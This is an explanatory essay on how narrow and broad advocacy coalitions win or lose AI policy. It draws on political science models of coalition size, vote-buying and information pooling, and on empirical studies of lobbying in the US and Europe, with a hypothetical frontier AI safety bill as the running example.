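# Narrow and broad coalitions in AI governance: when each can win policy

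## What an advocacy coalition is and how one holds together

An advocacy coalition is a set of organisations and officials who share beliefs about a policy and act together on it, often for years. *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?* (Weible and Ingold, 2018) describes the members as people with similar ideologies and worldviews who want to change a given policy. In a lobbying coalition, existing groups combine for a shorter time over one bill or issue. Both kinds have formed as legislators in the United States and Europe have drafted rules for artificial intelligence. AI safety nonprofits, child-protection charities, unions, civil rights groups and some technology companies have asked for regulation, together or separately. Other companies, investors and trade associations have combined to weaken or block it.

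People who want a law have to decide whom to ask for help. Suppose a state senator agrees to carry a bill requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state within three days. The advocate who wrote it has two allies, both small research nonprofits. Then a children's charity, a screenwriters' union and a privacy group offer to join. The charity wants limits on chatbots for minors, the union wants payment for scripts used as training data, and the privacy group wants a right to sue. If the advocate says yes, the campaign gains volunteers, money and access to legislators who have never heard of the nonprofits. It also gains opponents, because the bill could now affect every app company with teenage users. If the advocate says no, the bill stays at four pages but has very few supporters.

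### Size, breadth and the ask

A coalition's size, its breadth and what it asks for can vary separately. Size is the number of organisations, and breadth is how different their interests are. Forty AI safety groups make a large coalition that is not broad, while a union, a Catholic diocese and a chip-security start-up make a broad coalition of three. The ask is the specific policy that the coalition requests, and it can be narrow or wide whatever the membership. The advocate in the example could take on all the new partners and still ask only for safety plans and incident reports, provided the partners would settle for that. If they won't, the advocate has to dilute the ask to keep them, by either widening or weakening it.

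*Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, a 2025 article based on a survey of more than 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 states, reports that coalitions tend to have ten members or fewer and that groups belong to short-term and long-term coalitions at the same time.

### Why firms organise more easily than the public

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard account of which groups organise. People who would benefit from a law get the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so they have a reason to leave the work to others. The more people share the benefit, the smaller each person's stake and the less any one contribution matters. A few firms facing large costs from a law do not have this problem.

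Suppose the frontier bill is worth $5 to each of 40 million residents, or $200 million in all, and would cost five developers $20 million each, or $100 million in all. The bill is worth twice what it costs, but hardly any resident would give up an afternoon for $5, whereas it would make sense for each developer to spend $500,000 on lobbyists even if the other four spent nothing.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the same idea to classify regulatory politics by whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The AI examples here are not his.

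| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's term | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread widely | Spread widely | Majoritarian politics | Tax-funded research on AI safety |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Artists against developers over training data |
| Concentrated | Spread widely | Client politics | Tax breaks for data centres |
| Spread widely | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety reporting by frontier developers |

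Most proposals to regulate frontier developers belong in the last row. Wilson thought such laws could pass but usually needed an entrepreneur, meaning a legislator, official or campaigner who speaks for people who have not organised, often after a scandal or accident has caught the public's attention. Olson's logic also has known exceptions. A foundation can pay all of an advocacy group's costs, and some people join causes because they believe in them, regardless of their share of the gain.

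Still, the organised side tends to be present when policy is discussed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined the hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Senators choose their witnesses, so this does not directly measure lobbying effort, but it is what one would expect from Olson's argument.

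### Who joins and who does the work

An existing group can lobby alone or join an alliance. Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, modelled this choice as weighing how much an alliance improves the group's chances against how much it blurs the group's separate identity. Using interviews and a statistical analysis of groups' actual decisions, Hojnacki found that the disadvantages of joining probably outweigh the benefits when a group's interest in the issue is narrow or its potential allies have little to contribute. Joining looks better when the alliance already includes an organisation that others consider crucial to success, and when the group sees strong organised opposition. It also looks better to groups with expressive interests, which exist more to voice a conviction than to win a material benefit.

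An AI safety nonprofit facing the developers' lobbyists meets at least two of those conditions. But the screenwriters' union may care about only one clause of the frontier bill, and based on Hojnacki's findings, it might do better on its own.

A group can join a coalition and contribute very little. *Lobbying Together*, Hula's book based on 130 interviews with lobbyists and group leaders in transportation, education and civil rights, distinguishes the members who lead from "specialists" and "tag alongs", who may contribute only some technical advice or a name on the letterhead. Somebody has to draft the testimony and call the staff, but every member would rather somebody else did it, so Olson's free-rider problem also arises inside the coalition.

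Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, studied who does this work in US health policy. They identified the 171 most active groups in the field as of 2003 and traced their membership of 74 coalitions. A representative of each coalition then named its formal and informal leaders from the membership list. The average coalition had more than 14 of these groups as members and fewer than four as leaders.

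They also asked 95 congressional staff members, from both parties, which groups they dealt with regularly and which they found reliable. A group's partisan score was the number of Republican staff who named it on both counts minus the number of Democratic staff who did. A coalition's partisan diversity was the standard deviation of its members' scores, a measure of how spread out they were, and it ranged from 1.3 in the most uniform coalition to 9.8 in the most mixed. Each additional point of diversity was associated with about 30 percent higher odds that a given member was a leader. Heaney and Leifeld's explanation is that groups see a bipartisan membership as a sign that the coalition may win, and put their effort where it might succeed.

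Members who shared many other coalitions with their partners also seemed more likely to lead, but this result disappears when the model leaves out how many coalitions each group had joined. The finding on party held in every version of the model.

This finding concerns partisan diversity, not breadth in general. Heaney and Leifeld also tested variety in members' age, lobbying budgets, type and policy field, and none had a significant effect. In one of their examples, a health insurance coalition, 8 of 12 members counted as leaders. The coalition scored high on partisan diversity, but its members were business associations, some moderate and some strongly partisan, that had worked together before. By the definition of breadth used here, it was rather narrow. The leadership measure may also be biased, because it relied on one informant per coalition, who may have found members from opposite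 parties more noticeable. Whether breadth raises a coalition's chance of success is a separate question from leadership, with its own models and evidence.

### Shared beliefs

The explanations so far assume that coalition members act on calculation. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, who published the Advocacy Coalition Framework in 1988, started from belief instead. They wanted to explain long disputes in which goals conflict, experts disagree and several levels of government take part. They studied policy subsystems, each made up of everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as water in California. This includes legislators and lobbyists, as well as agency staff, researchers and journalists who specialise in the subject.

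Sabatier and Weible's chapter in *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007) sorts coalition members' beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs concern human nature, the priority of liberty or equality, and the proper roles of government and markets in general. People acquire them largely in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy subsystem and cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts, and who should have the authority to act. They are also very hard to change. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules and budget of a particular programme, and shift more easily. In AI policy, whether a government should be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model is a policy core question, while whether a developer gets three days or fifteen to report an incident is a secondary one.

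Shared beliefs at the middle level do most to hold a coalition together. Sabatier and Weible suggest that the strongest bond may be a shared preference on a question that has long divided the whole subsystem, such as whether to allow drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Allies who share such a preference can compromise on a reporting deadline and still want the same thing next year. If they agree only on the deadline, they have no reason to keep working together once the bill passes or fails.

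Coalition members do not always need to agree at the deep core. Some conservatives who generally prefer markets accept a good deal of government intervention on water pollution because they see that the market has failed there. Coalitions can therefore cross the usual left–right line. Members who share a position may still disagree about other things. In California, commercial and recreational fishers together opposed new marine protected areas, but they disagreed about what was causing the problem, and the coalition was visibly split in two.

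A coalition's opponents also help hold it together. People remember defeats better than victories and filter new information through what they already believe, so each side comes to see the other as more powerful and more wicked than it probably is. Sabatier and his colleagues called this the devil shift. It strengthens the ties within each coalition and makes it harder for opposing coalitions to reach a deal.

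A coalition of convenience needs much less, since its members may want the same vote for unrelated reasons. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) judges that such alliances may be most useful where speed matters more than long-term coordination, and notes that some grow into stable advocacy coalitions. Coalitions of convenience may also be the normal form on a new issue. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) points out that actors facing a new problem often do not yet have settled views, which makes like-minded partners hard to find. Earlier studies of young subsystems found people coordinating because they had a common opponent, trusted one another, or stood to gain materially. The framework's predictions, by contrast, come mainly from disputes that had run for a decade or more.

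### Baptists and bootleggers

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, noticed that industry representatives sometimes feared losing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day.

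Yandle's later article *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* refines the claim, arguing that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. The Baptists give a public reason for the law and monitor its enforcement, while the bootleggers provide money and political help, mostly out of sight. The two groups care about different parts of the law. A Baptist might welcome any limit on Sunday drinking, but a bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday *sales* and would fight a ban on consumption. Yandle's favourite example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning cleaner coal. Most environmental groups welcomed it. So did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because the rule removed much of the advantage of low-sulphur western coal.

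For the advocate with the frontier bill, this kind of breadth is the most tempting and perhaps the riskiest. A large developer that already writes safety plans might support a law requiring them, particularly if a smaller rival would struggle to comply. It would then pay close attention to how the law defines its terms. The cash bail industry had a similar stake in a 2019 Idaho bill on algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, because those algorithms threatened its business.

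The theory explains a little too much. Yandle remarked that once one knows it, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere. But a firm may profit from a rule without its support having been decisive or the rule being bad. The milder observation is well founded. A Cato Institute review of Frank Baumgartner and colleagues' research on Washington lobbying reports that interests rarely lobby alone, and that businesses and citizens' groups are not always on opposite sides.

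### The coalitions in AI policy

Researchers have begun to map these alignments in AI policy, and they do not split neatly between industry and civil society. In 2020, before it proposed the EU AI Act, the European Commission asked organisations to rate the importance of mandatory requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight. On a five-point scale, non-governmental organisations based in the EU averaged about 4.7 and businesses about 4.2. Businesses as a group therefore accepted that there should be a law, though they wanted a lighter one than the non-governmental organisations did. Technology companies differed little from other firms. But such support is easy to give before anyone has seen a draft. When the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for looser rules.

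In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) sorted the position papers from the same consultation into six clusters by the themes they stressed. NGOs wrote about 44 percent of the papers in the cluster most concerned with rights, while companies and business associations wrote about 70 percent of those in the cluster most concerned with compliance costs. The largest cluster focused mainly on standards, certification and workable oversight, and it included papers from companies, universities, NGOs and public bodies. Lake does not treat these groups of similar documents as alliances, but they suggest where an advocate might find partners outside the usual circle. Lake also found that the final Act resembled the claims about enforceable duties and procedures more than the broad appeals to ethics or innovation. Any law would consist largely of duties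 and procedures, so the resemblance does not show who had influence.

Early coalitions on AI policy in the United States were loose. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed four bills that became law in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found support from both parties for starting to regulate AI, no settled coalitions, and considerable freedom for advocates to choose how to present the subject. In Colorado, limits on facial recognition won bipartisan support when sponsors treated them as an issue for schools as well as policing. Some of the agreement was shallow. Both parties could accept light duties such as notice and consent, Republicans perhaps because the duties were light and Democrats perhaps because they hoped for more later. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part,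 and the study covers no failed bills, so it probably overstates how much the parties agreed. The paper reports that lobbying has since become more coordinated and partisan divisions sharper.

Accounts of national AI politics disagree about who the sides are. *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US* (Müller-Perron and a co-author), a conference paper on the Biden years, describes two coalitions, one that wanted minimal regulation and one that wanted stricter controls. By April 2026, *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) was reporting a contest over federal law between a "child-first" coalition and AI accelerationists, who want faster development with few restraints. The membership may have changed, or the writers may have grouped the same people differently. Either way, advocates in this field cannot yet count on finding an existing coalition whose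 members have worked together for a decade.

### Where a US bill can fail

A coalition also has to suit the places where a bill can die. A veto point is a person or body whose refusal alone stops it. An ordinary federal bill faces a series of them:

- The chair of each committee with jurisdiction, in the House and in the Senate, can decline to take the bill up, and a committee majority can vote it down.
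- House leaders and the Rules Committee largely control whether it reaches the floor, and which amendments members may offer. It then needs a majority.
- The Senate majority leader controls that chamber's schedule. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block one.
- Both chambers must pass the same text, which gives each a second chance to refuse.
- The president can veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

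Sponsors can get around some of these obstacles. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators can challenge any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Sponsors can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. The 60-vote threshold still applies, but such a bill is harder to refuse, and the leaders who negotiate the final text decide what stays in.

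State bills usually have fewer steps to clear than federal ones. They go through committees and a floor vote in each chamber (Nebraska has only one), then to the governor. Few states have anything like the Senate's 60-vote rule, so the outcome of many AI bills depends on whether the governor signs them. Governors can threaten a veto to bargain over the text. In California, the appropriations committees can also hold back a bill that would cost the state money, with little public explanation, and the legislature has not overridden a governor's veto in more than four decades. Californians can bypass both the committees and the governor by putting a law directly to the voters, if they can pay to collect enough signatures.

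Even after a state law passes, a court may strike it down, or Congress may preempt it by passing a federal law that replaces state laws on the same matter. Floor preemption is milder and replaces only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

Opponents of a bill have an advantage because they can stop it at any one of these points, while its supporters must get through them all. If a bill had to clear six points and had an 80 percent chance at each, independently of the others, it would become law about 26 percent of the time. Real chances are not independent, since a popular bill does better everywhere, but the opponents still have the advantage. A new partner's value to the supporters therefore depends on whether it can help them get through a particular point. A union with thousands of members may have no influence on a committee chair who has never needed its votes, while one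 small business association that the chair trusts could win the chair's support.

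## Models and evidence on how large a coalition should be

An advocate for a frontier AI bill needs organisations to campaign for it and legislators to vote for it. The classic models of coalition size are about legislators, but they are still relevant to choosing partner organisations, because a partner usually wants something in return for joining and is worth having only if it helps to win or keep votes.

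### Riker's minimum winning coalition

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that in contests where the winners gain only what the losers lose, people form coalitions just large enough to win. Suppose any three of five players can form a majority and take 15 points from each of the other two, which gives the winners 10 points each. Four players can take 20 points from the fifth, or 5 each, and all five together have nobody to take from. Three players who can already win would therefore each gain less if they admitted a fourth.

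Riker called this the size principle. *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani, 2026) sets out his conditions for it. The game must be zero-sum, as in the example, and the players must be rational, have perfect information and be able to pay one another.

Laws to regulate AI do not fit these conditions well. If the frontier bill makes a disaster less likely, an extra supporter does not reduce anybody's protection, so the existing supporters do not have to split a prize with the newcomer. Riker thought the zero-sum assumption was plausible for elections and votes, which have a winner and a loser. Martin Shubik, a game theorist who refereed the manuscript, thought that Riker relied on it too heavily and that much of the analysis would hold without it.

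Incomplete information is a more practical problem. When Riker applied his theory to real politics, he predicted that coalitions would grow only until their members believed they were large enough to win. An advocate who has promises from 21 of 40 state senators, but expects two to change their minds, needs at least two more promises.

Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory* traces the debate over Riker's claim through the 1970s. Robert Butterworth used the five-player game above to show that a surplus member might give the others points to stay in the coalition. If three members of a winning foursome expel the fourth, that player goes from gaining 5 points to losing 15. By giving 6 points to each of the other three, the fourth player would lose only 13, and they would each have 11 instead of the 10 they would get as a threesome. Riker replied that this amounted to a three-player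 coalition worth 33 points, when the rules of the game allowed it only 30.

Later work partly supported Riker. Kenneth Shepsle found that neither side had based its argument on a formal definition of a stable outcome, and concluded that forces push coalitions towards the minimum size but do not keep them there. Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith then showed that the size principle holds, in a large class of games, if every subgroup within a coalition must get at least what it could win alone. Butterworth's four-player coalition does not meet this condition, because the fourth player and any two of the others have 9 points between them and could break away and win 30.

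Similarly, in lobbying, a trade association that expects the frontier bill to pass might support it in return for one change to a definition, because the association would do worse if others wrote the definition without it. The coalition concedes little to gain such a member, but the member may leave as soon as somebody offers better terms.

Riker's size principle has described legislatures poorly. One response to Butterworth's *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* reports that roll calls in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate the principle, and expresses doubt that either it or Butterworth's modification applies to large bodies.

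### When a larger majority costs less

Unlike Riker's model, *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) lets the losing side try to break up the winning coalition. One side makes offers to legislators, and the other side sees those offers before trying to buy back enough votes to win. A bare majority is fragile because the opponent can defeat it by winning over a single member. Groseclose and Snyder concluded that the cheapest winning coalition is generally larger than the minimum, and that minimum winning coalitions should be rare.

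Suppose nine legislators will vote on the frontier bill, which needs five votes to pass. The developers will spend up to W to defeat it. Assume at first that all nine are indifferent to the bill. If the advocate recruits exactly five, the developers need to turn only one and can spend all of W on that person. Since they could pick any of the five, the advocate must give each one a reason to stay that is worth W, for a total cost of 5W.

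With six members, the developers must win over two, so they can spend only W/2 on each. With m members, they must win over m−4, so each member needs to gain W/(m−4) more from voting yes than from voting no. This surplus has to be the same for everyone, because the developers would start with whoever had the least. The total cost is therefore mW/(m−4), which is 3W for six members and 1.8W for all nine.

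Some legislators start out against the bill, so the advocate should not always recruit the whole legislature. Suppose the first five are still indifferent, but the sixth, seventh, eighth and ninth need 0.2W, 0.4W, 0.8W and 1.6W respectively just to overcome their reluctance.

| Members | Members the opponent must turn | Surplus for each | Total surplus | Total reluctance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
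| 5 | 1 | 1.00W | 5.00W | 0 | 5.00W |
| 6 | 2 | 0.50W | 3.00W | 0.2W | 3.20W |
| 7 | 3 | 0.33W | 2.33W | 0.6W | 2.93W |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25W | 2.00W | 1.4W | 3.40W |
| 9 | 5 | 0.20W | 1.80W | 3.0W | 4.80W |

The cheapest coalition has seven members. Adding the seventh costs 0.4W to compensate for that member's reluctance, but reduces the total surplus by about 0.67W. Adding an eighth would cost 0.8W and reduce the surplus by only 0.33W.

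Even the cheapest coalition costs almost three times what the opponent would spend, so the advocate needs the equivalent of $2.93 million to secure a bill that the developers would pay $1 million to stop. In the model, the advocate tries only if it can afford that much, in which case it wins and the developers spend nothing because they can see that they would lose. Real opponents often spend heavily and lose anyway, so the model leaves something out, most obviously that neither side knows exactly what the other will pay.

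The result also depends on who moves last. Fehrler and Schneider (2019) review the dispute over the order of moves in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*. Groseclose and Snyder argued that supporters of a new law naturally move first, since a bill must beat the status quo, whose defenders can wait and respond. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected that both sides can approach legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder's order seems more realistic for AI bills, because a sponsor has to publish a text and the companies it affects can keep lobbying until the governor signs.

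Fehrler and Schneider tested both versions with students in Zurich, who played the two lobbies while a computer played the legislators. In the games with seven legislators, 82 students made their offers in turn and 80 made them simultaneously. The theory predicts that the first mover should bribe all seven legislators when they are nearly indifferent. When they strongly prefer the status quo, it should bribe four against a weak opponent and six against a stronger one.

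The students did buy supermajorities, and they bribed fewer legislators when the legislators were more reluctant. The exact numbers of bribes matched the model less closely. When the legislators were reluctant and the opponent became stronger, the average number of bribes fell instead of rising, because about a third of the first movers offered nothing. Most of the predicted differences between scenarios also appeared when both sides moved at the same time, but the model fitted less well.

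Fehrler and Schneider also solved the game in which both sides make offers to three nearly indifferent legislators at the same time. The side that wants change should buy all three votes only a quarter of the time and two otherwise. It pays less than half as much as when it has to move first, but accepts a small risk of losing. A large surplus of votes is therefore most useful against an opponent who can wait and respond.

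A strong opponent also changes which legislators need attention. An earlier model, *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder 1991), found that lobbyists should pay most to legislators who are slightly opposed, not to firm supporters or firm opponents. In one of Fehrler and Schneider's scenarios, three of seven legislators favour the change and four are against it. If the opposing lobby is weak, the lobby for the change only has to pay one of the four. If the opposing lobby is five times stronger, it should secure six votes and pay for all of them, including those of its three supporters, because the opponent could otherwise buy the supporters cheaply. Similarly, an advocate who stops visiting a bill's early supporters once they have promised their votes may make it easier for a strong opponent to win them over.

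### When the payment is a concession

A payment in these models is anything that makes a legislator prefer to vote yes, whether money, campaign volunteers, praise from a local hospital or an amendment to the bill. Advocates without much money mostly offer amendments, which work differently from money.

An amendment made to win one legislator changes the bill for all the others, whereas a payment to one legislator does not. Suppose the seventh legislator in the example will vote yes only if the bill exempts smaller developers, and the exemption reduces each of the first five legislators' support by 0.1W. The advocate must then pay those five another 0.5W in total to keep their votes. This raises the cost of a coalition of seven from 2.93W to 3.43W, so the cheapest coalition has six members, at 3.2W.

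Other amendments make a coalition easier to enlarge. Moving the reporting deadline from three days to fifteen might satisfy four hesitant legislators at once, in which case a larger coalition would require hardly more concessions than a small one.

Concessions also reduce what the advocate wins. Unlike a cash payment of 2.93W, which would leave the bill intact, amendments could win all nine votes for a bill that no longer requires anything of the developers. The advocate should stop adding votes when the provisions given up for the next vote are worth more than the improvement in the bill's chances.

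An advocate can use organisations to reward legislators for their support. If a union campaigns for a hesitant legislator, the advocate owes the union whatever it asked for when it joined the coalition. A union whose members live only in the districts of safe supporters is less useful, though it may still help stop the developers from winning those supporters over.

A surplus of votes also helps little when one person decides. Extra support in the legislature does not reduce the effort developers can put into persuading a governor to veto the bill, unless its supporters are numerous enough to override the veto and willing to do so. In the US Senate, where ending debate takes 60 votes, a coalition of exactly 60 is as fragile as the five in the example. With a coalition of 70, opponents would have to win over 11 senators.

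### Sharing information or hiding it

Partners can also help persuade a policymaker that a proposal is good. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) presents a model in which, contrary to the usual assumption, a coalition only sometimes combines what its members know, and agreement between unlikely allies is only sometimes evidence in itself.

The model has two groups and one policymaker. Each group has a favourite version of a policy, and the distance between the two versions measures how far the groups' interests differ. Any version may be good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. A group can pay to investigate a version, and it can hide the result but not forge it. The policymaker cares only about quality and has an alternative, which may be the status quo or a rival proposal. Each group wants a policy close to its favourite version. The groups can lobby separately,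 or form a coalition and back a single version.

What the groups do depends on how good the policymaker's alternative is. Suppose, for example, that a version has a 25 percent chance of being good, and that an investigation gives a favourable result for 60 percent of good versions and 10 percent of bad ones. One favourable result raises the chance that the version is good to about 67 percent, and two raise it to about 92 percent. If the policymaker knows only that at least one of two investigations was favourable, the chance is about 60 percent. The table shows what two groups with moderately different interests would do if investigating is cheap.

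| Chance that the alternative is good | Evidence the policymaker needs | What the groups do |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | No available evidence is enough | They do not lobby |
| 80% | Two favourable results | They share their results |
| 63% | One favourable result, if only one group investigated | One investigates and the other lends its name |
| 50% | One favourable result, even if the other group's was bad | The second investigates if the first fails, and they hide the failure |

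With an alternative at 80 percent, the coalition pools information. One group investigates first, and the other investigates only if the first result is favourable. This saves effort and can lead two groups to lobby when neither would have done so alone. As a result, the policymaker learns more.

At 50 percent, the coalition hides unfavourable results. If the first investigation goes badly, the second group runs another, and the coalition shows the policymaker only a favourable result. The policymaker knows this may be happening but cannot tell whether a second result exists, because investigating costs money and the groups may not have paid for a second investigation. A proposal with a 60 percent chance of being good still beats the alternative, so the policymaker accepts it.

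If the groups had competed, each would have needed to show a good result to win. With these numbers, the policymaker's expected gain over the alternative is about half as large under the coalition as under competition.

At 63 percent, the policymaker would reject a favourable result if both groups might have investigated, so the groups do better if the second does not investigate. By compromising instead of competing, they produce less information than they would have separately.

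Whether groups form a coalition also depends on how much their goals differ. When the alternative is weak and the groups want nearly the same thing, they lobby separately, because two proposals have a better chance of success than one and each group would be happy with either. As their goals diverge, a coalition becomes attractive because each group wants to avoid the other's version.

Cooperation breaks down when the groups' preferred policies are too far apart. If the policymaker needs two favourable results, a compromise would be so far from what each group wants that investigating is not worth the effort, and the groups give up. If one result would be enough, groups that are very far apart agree not to lobby, because each would rather keep the status quo than risk the other's proposal. A privacy group and a police association that both dislike the current rules on facial recognition might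 make such an agreement.

Dodyk assumes that learning about one version of a policy reveals nothing about another. That is implausible for versions that differ only in whether the reporting deadline is three days or fifteen. He acknowledges that relaxing the assumption changes the analysis, though he thinks the broad message would still hold. The model also leaves out policymakers who worry about the next election.

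Even so, it complicates the evidence on coalition breadth. If coalitions of moderately different groups tend to succeed, that could be because they reveal more information or because they conceal more. The advocate might not mind which explanation is right, but a legislator trying to judge the frontier bill should care.

### Studies of real coalitions

Dodyk reports that Mahoney and Baumgartner (2004) and another early study found either no correlation or a negative one between lobbying in a coalition and success. Later researchers asked which coalitions succeed. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced US federal agencies when they showed a consensus and included members who could supply technical information. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) found that coalitions were likely to succeed in Congress when government officials belonged to them. These findings suggest that advocates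 may gain more from recruiting an engineer who can answer an agency's questions, or an official who already supports the bill, than from adding several other members.

The best evidence on Congress concerns an early stage, when a committee decides whether to take up a bill. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Geoff Lorenz describes a study of more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014. The study used the nonprofit MapLight's records of which organisations had publicly supported or opposed each bill. Committees were more likely to consider bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes.

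Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and the supporters' campaign contributions had no detectable effect. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that can survive the later stages, and that they see varied support as a sign that a bill has backing in many districts. Varied support was more strongly associated with success under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy both parties.

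Two Republican bills from 2017 illustrate the difference between size and breadth. More organisations opposed that year's tax cuts than supported them, but the supporters were more varied, and the bill passed. The opponents of repealing the Affordable Care Act were much more varied than the supporters, and the repeal failed. Lorenz offers these only as examples, and the two bills also differed in other ways.

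MapLight covered only about a fifth of the bills introduced and tended to choose prominent ones. It also recorded organisations that took the same side, whether or not they had worked together.

California's records are more complete. Committee staff there list every organisation that sends a letter for or against a bill, and these lists cover more than 33,000 bills from 1997 to 2018. Bills did better in the legislature when they had more supporters and more types of supporter. Each supporter above the average was associated with 1 to 3 percent higher odds of passing both chambers. Having the greatest possible variety of supporters, rather than a single type, was associated with 20 to 25 percent higher odds, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 55 percent.

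Coalitions that were both very large and very varied saw diminishing returns. Among the quarter of bills whose supporters had most often taken the same side before, variety seemed to matter and size did not. However, the result for variety is not very robust, since variety made little difference to bills that racial minority organisations did not support. The figures also don't cover what happens after a bill reaches the governor, and several AI bills have run into trouble at that stage.

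Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) examined 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Junk measured how far each coalition got what it wanted and how varied its members were. For example, a coalition of business associations and nongovernmental organisations would count as more diverse than one of businesses alone.

Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of attention from lobbyists, but less successful on issues that attracted little. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so they value a sign of wide support. Coalition members also have more reason to settle their differences when they face competition. On a quiet issue, members still have to compromise and coordinate, but policymakers value wide support less.

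In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) studied lobbying of US federal agencies, which must publish draft rules and respond to the comments they receive. She collected comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she said she measured influence by using plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a comment shared with the final rule, because agencies often copy the wording that groups suggest.

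Agencies adopted more from coalitions that combined different types of organisation, such as a company and an advocacy group. Combining Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups did not increase adoption. By contrast, Heaney and Leifeld found that members of bipartisan health coalitions were more likely to take on leadership. Bipartisan membership may encourage a coalition's members without persuading agency staff.

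Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence when they were larger, had more resources and worked on less salient issues. The result on resources may depend on the details of the analysis, since Dwidar reported no such relationship in 2019.

### Why Junk and Dwidar seem to disagree

Junk compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones at each level of public attention and found that diverse coalitions do well on salient issues. Dwidar found that coalitions in general have more influence on issues that are not salient, when fewer people are paying attention. Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons, as these invented success rates show.

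| | Uniform coalition | Diverse coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Few lobbyists active | 60% | 50% |
| Many lobbyists active | 15% | 40% |

Diverse and uniform coalitions both do better when few lobbyists are active, as Dwidar found. Diversity helps only when many are active, as Junk found. If few lobbyists are active on half the issues and many on the other half, diverse coalitions win 45 percent of the time overall and uniform ones 37.5 percent. This also fits Dwidar's finding that diversity helps on average.

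Some real disagreement may remain. The proposals went to different kinds of officials. An agency has to answer comments even on an obscure rule, and its staff may welcome the knowledge that a varied coalition brings. A minister dealing with an issue that gets little public attention can agree with the one association that has taken an interest. The researchers also measured success differently, which matters because a coalition can get its wording into a rule and still lose on the question it cared about most.

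Both researchers measured attention among lobbyists and other people involved in the policy, not among the public. The two can differ. A bill on AI companions for children may make the evening news while few organisations lobby on it, and a technical rule on chip exports may draw many lobbyists but little news coverage. Neither study directly shows how much a broad coalition helps when the public is paying attention.

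### Why the correlations do not prove cause

If groups tend to build coalitions for bills that are hard to pass, a simple comparison of pass rates can hide the coalitions' benefit. Suppose 100 bills are easy to pass and 100 are hard. Without a coalition, 60 percent of the easy bills and 10 percent of the hard ones pass. A coalition raises either kind of bill's chance by ten percentage points, but groups form coalitions for 80 of the hard bills and only 20 of the easy ones. Of the 100 bills with coalitions, 30 pass, compared with 50 of the 100 without. Coalitions appear to do harm, even though each one raised its bill's chance of passing. This could explain some of the discouraging early results.

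The bias can also run the other way. Many organisations may endorse a bill only when it already looks likely to pass. A committee chair who has decided to take up a bill may ask a range of groups to support it, in which case the chair's decision produced the coalition. Similarly, a comment may resemble a final rule because the commenters guessed what the agency was going to do. To test whether copying from the draft rule explained the results, Dwidar removed quotations of it from about 225 comments. The new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so copying does not explain the results, though correct guesses about the agency's plans still might.

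Researchers can adjust for some differences between bills, for instance by comparing bills on the same topic or from the same party, but they cannot easily adjust for what a coalition gave up. A modest proposal attracts more partners and also meets less resistance, so broad coalitions could succeed more often even if their breadth persuaded nobody. Measuring success by whether a coalition got what it asked for makes this problem worse, because a coalition can succeed more easily by asking for less.

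Suppose a business association joins the frontier campaign after the advocate extends the reporting deadline to fifteen days and drops the fines, and a committee then approves the bill. A researcher would record this as a success for a broad coalition. But the researcher could not tell from that record whether the committee approved the bill because the association supported it or because the bill was weaker, or whether the advocate could have won with the fines included.

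## The US tobacco law of 2009

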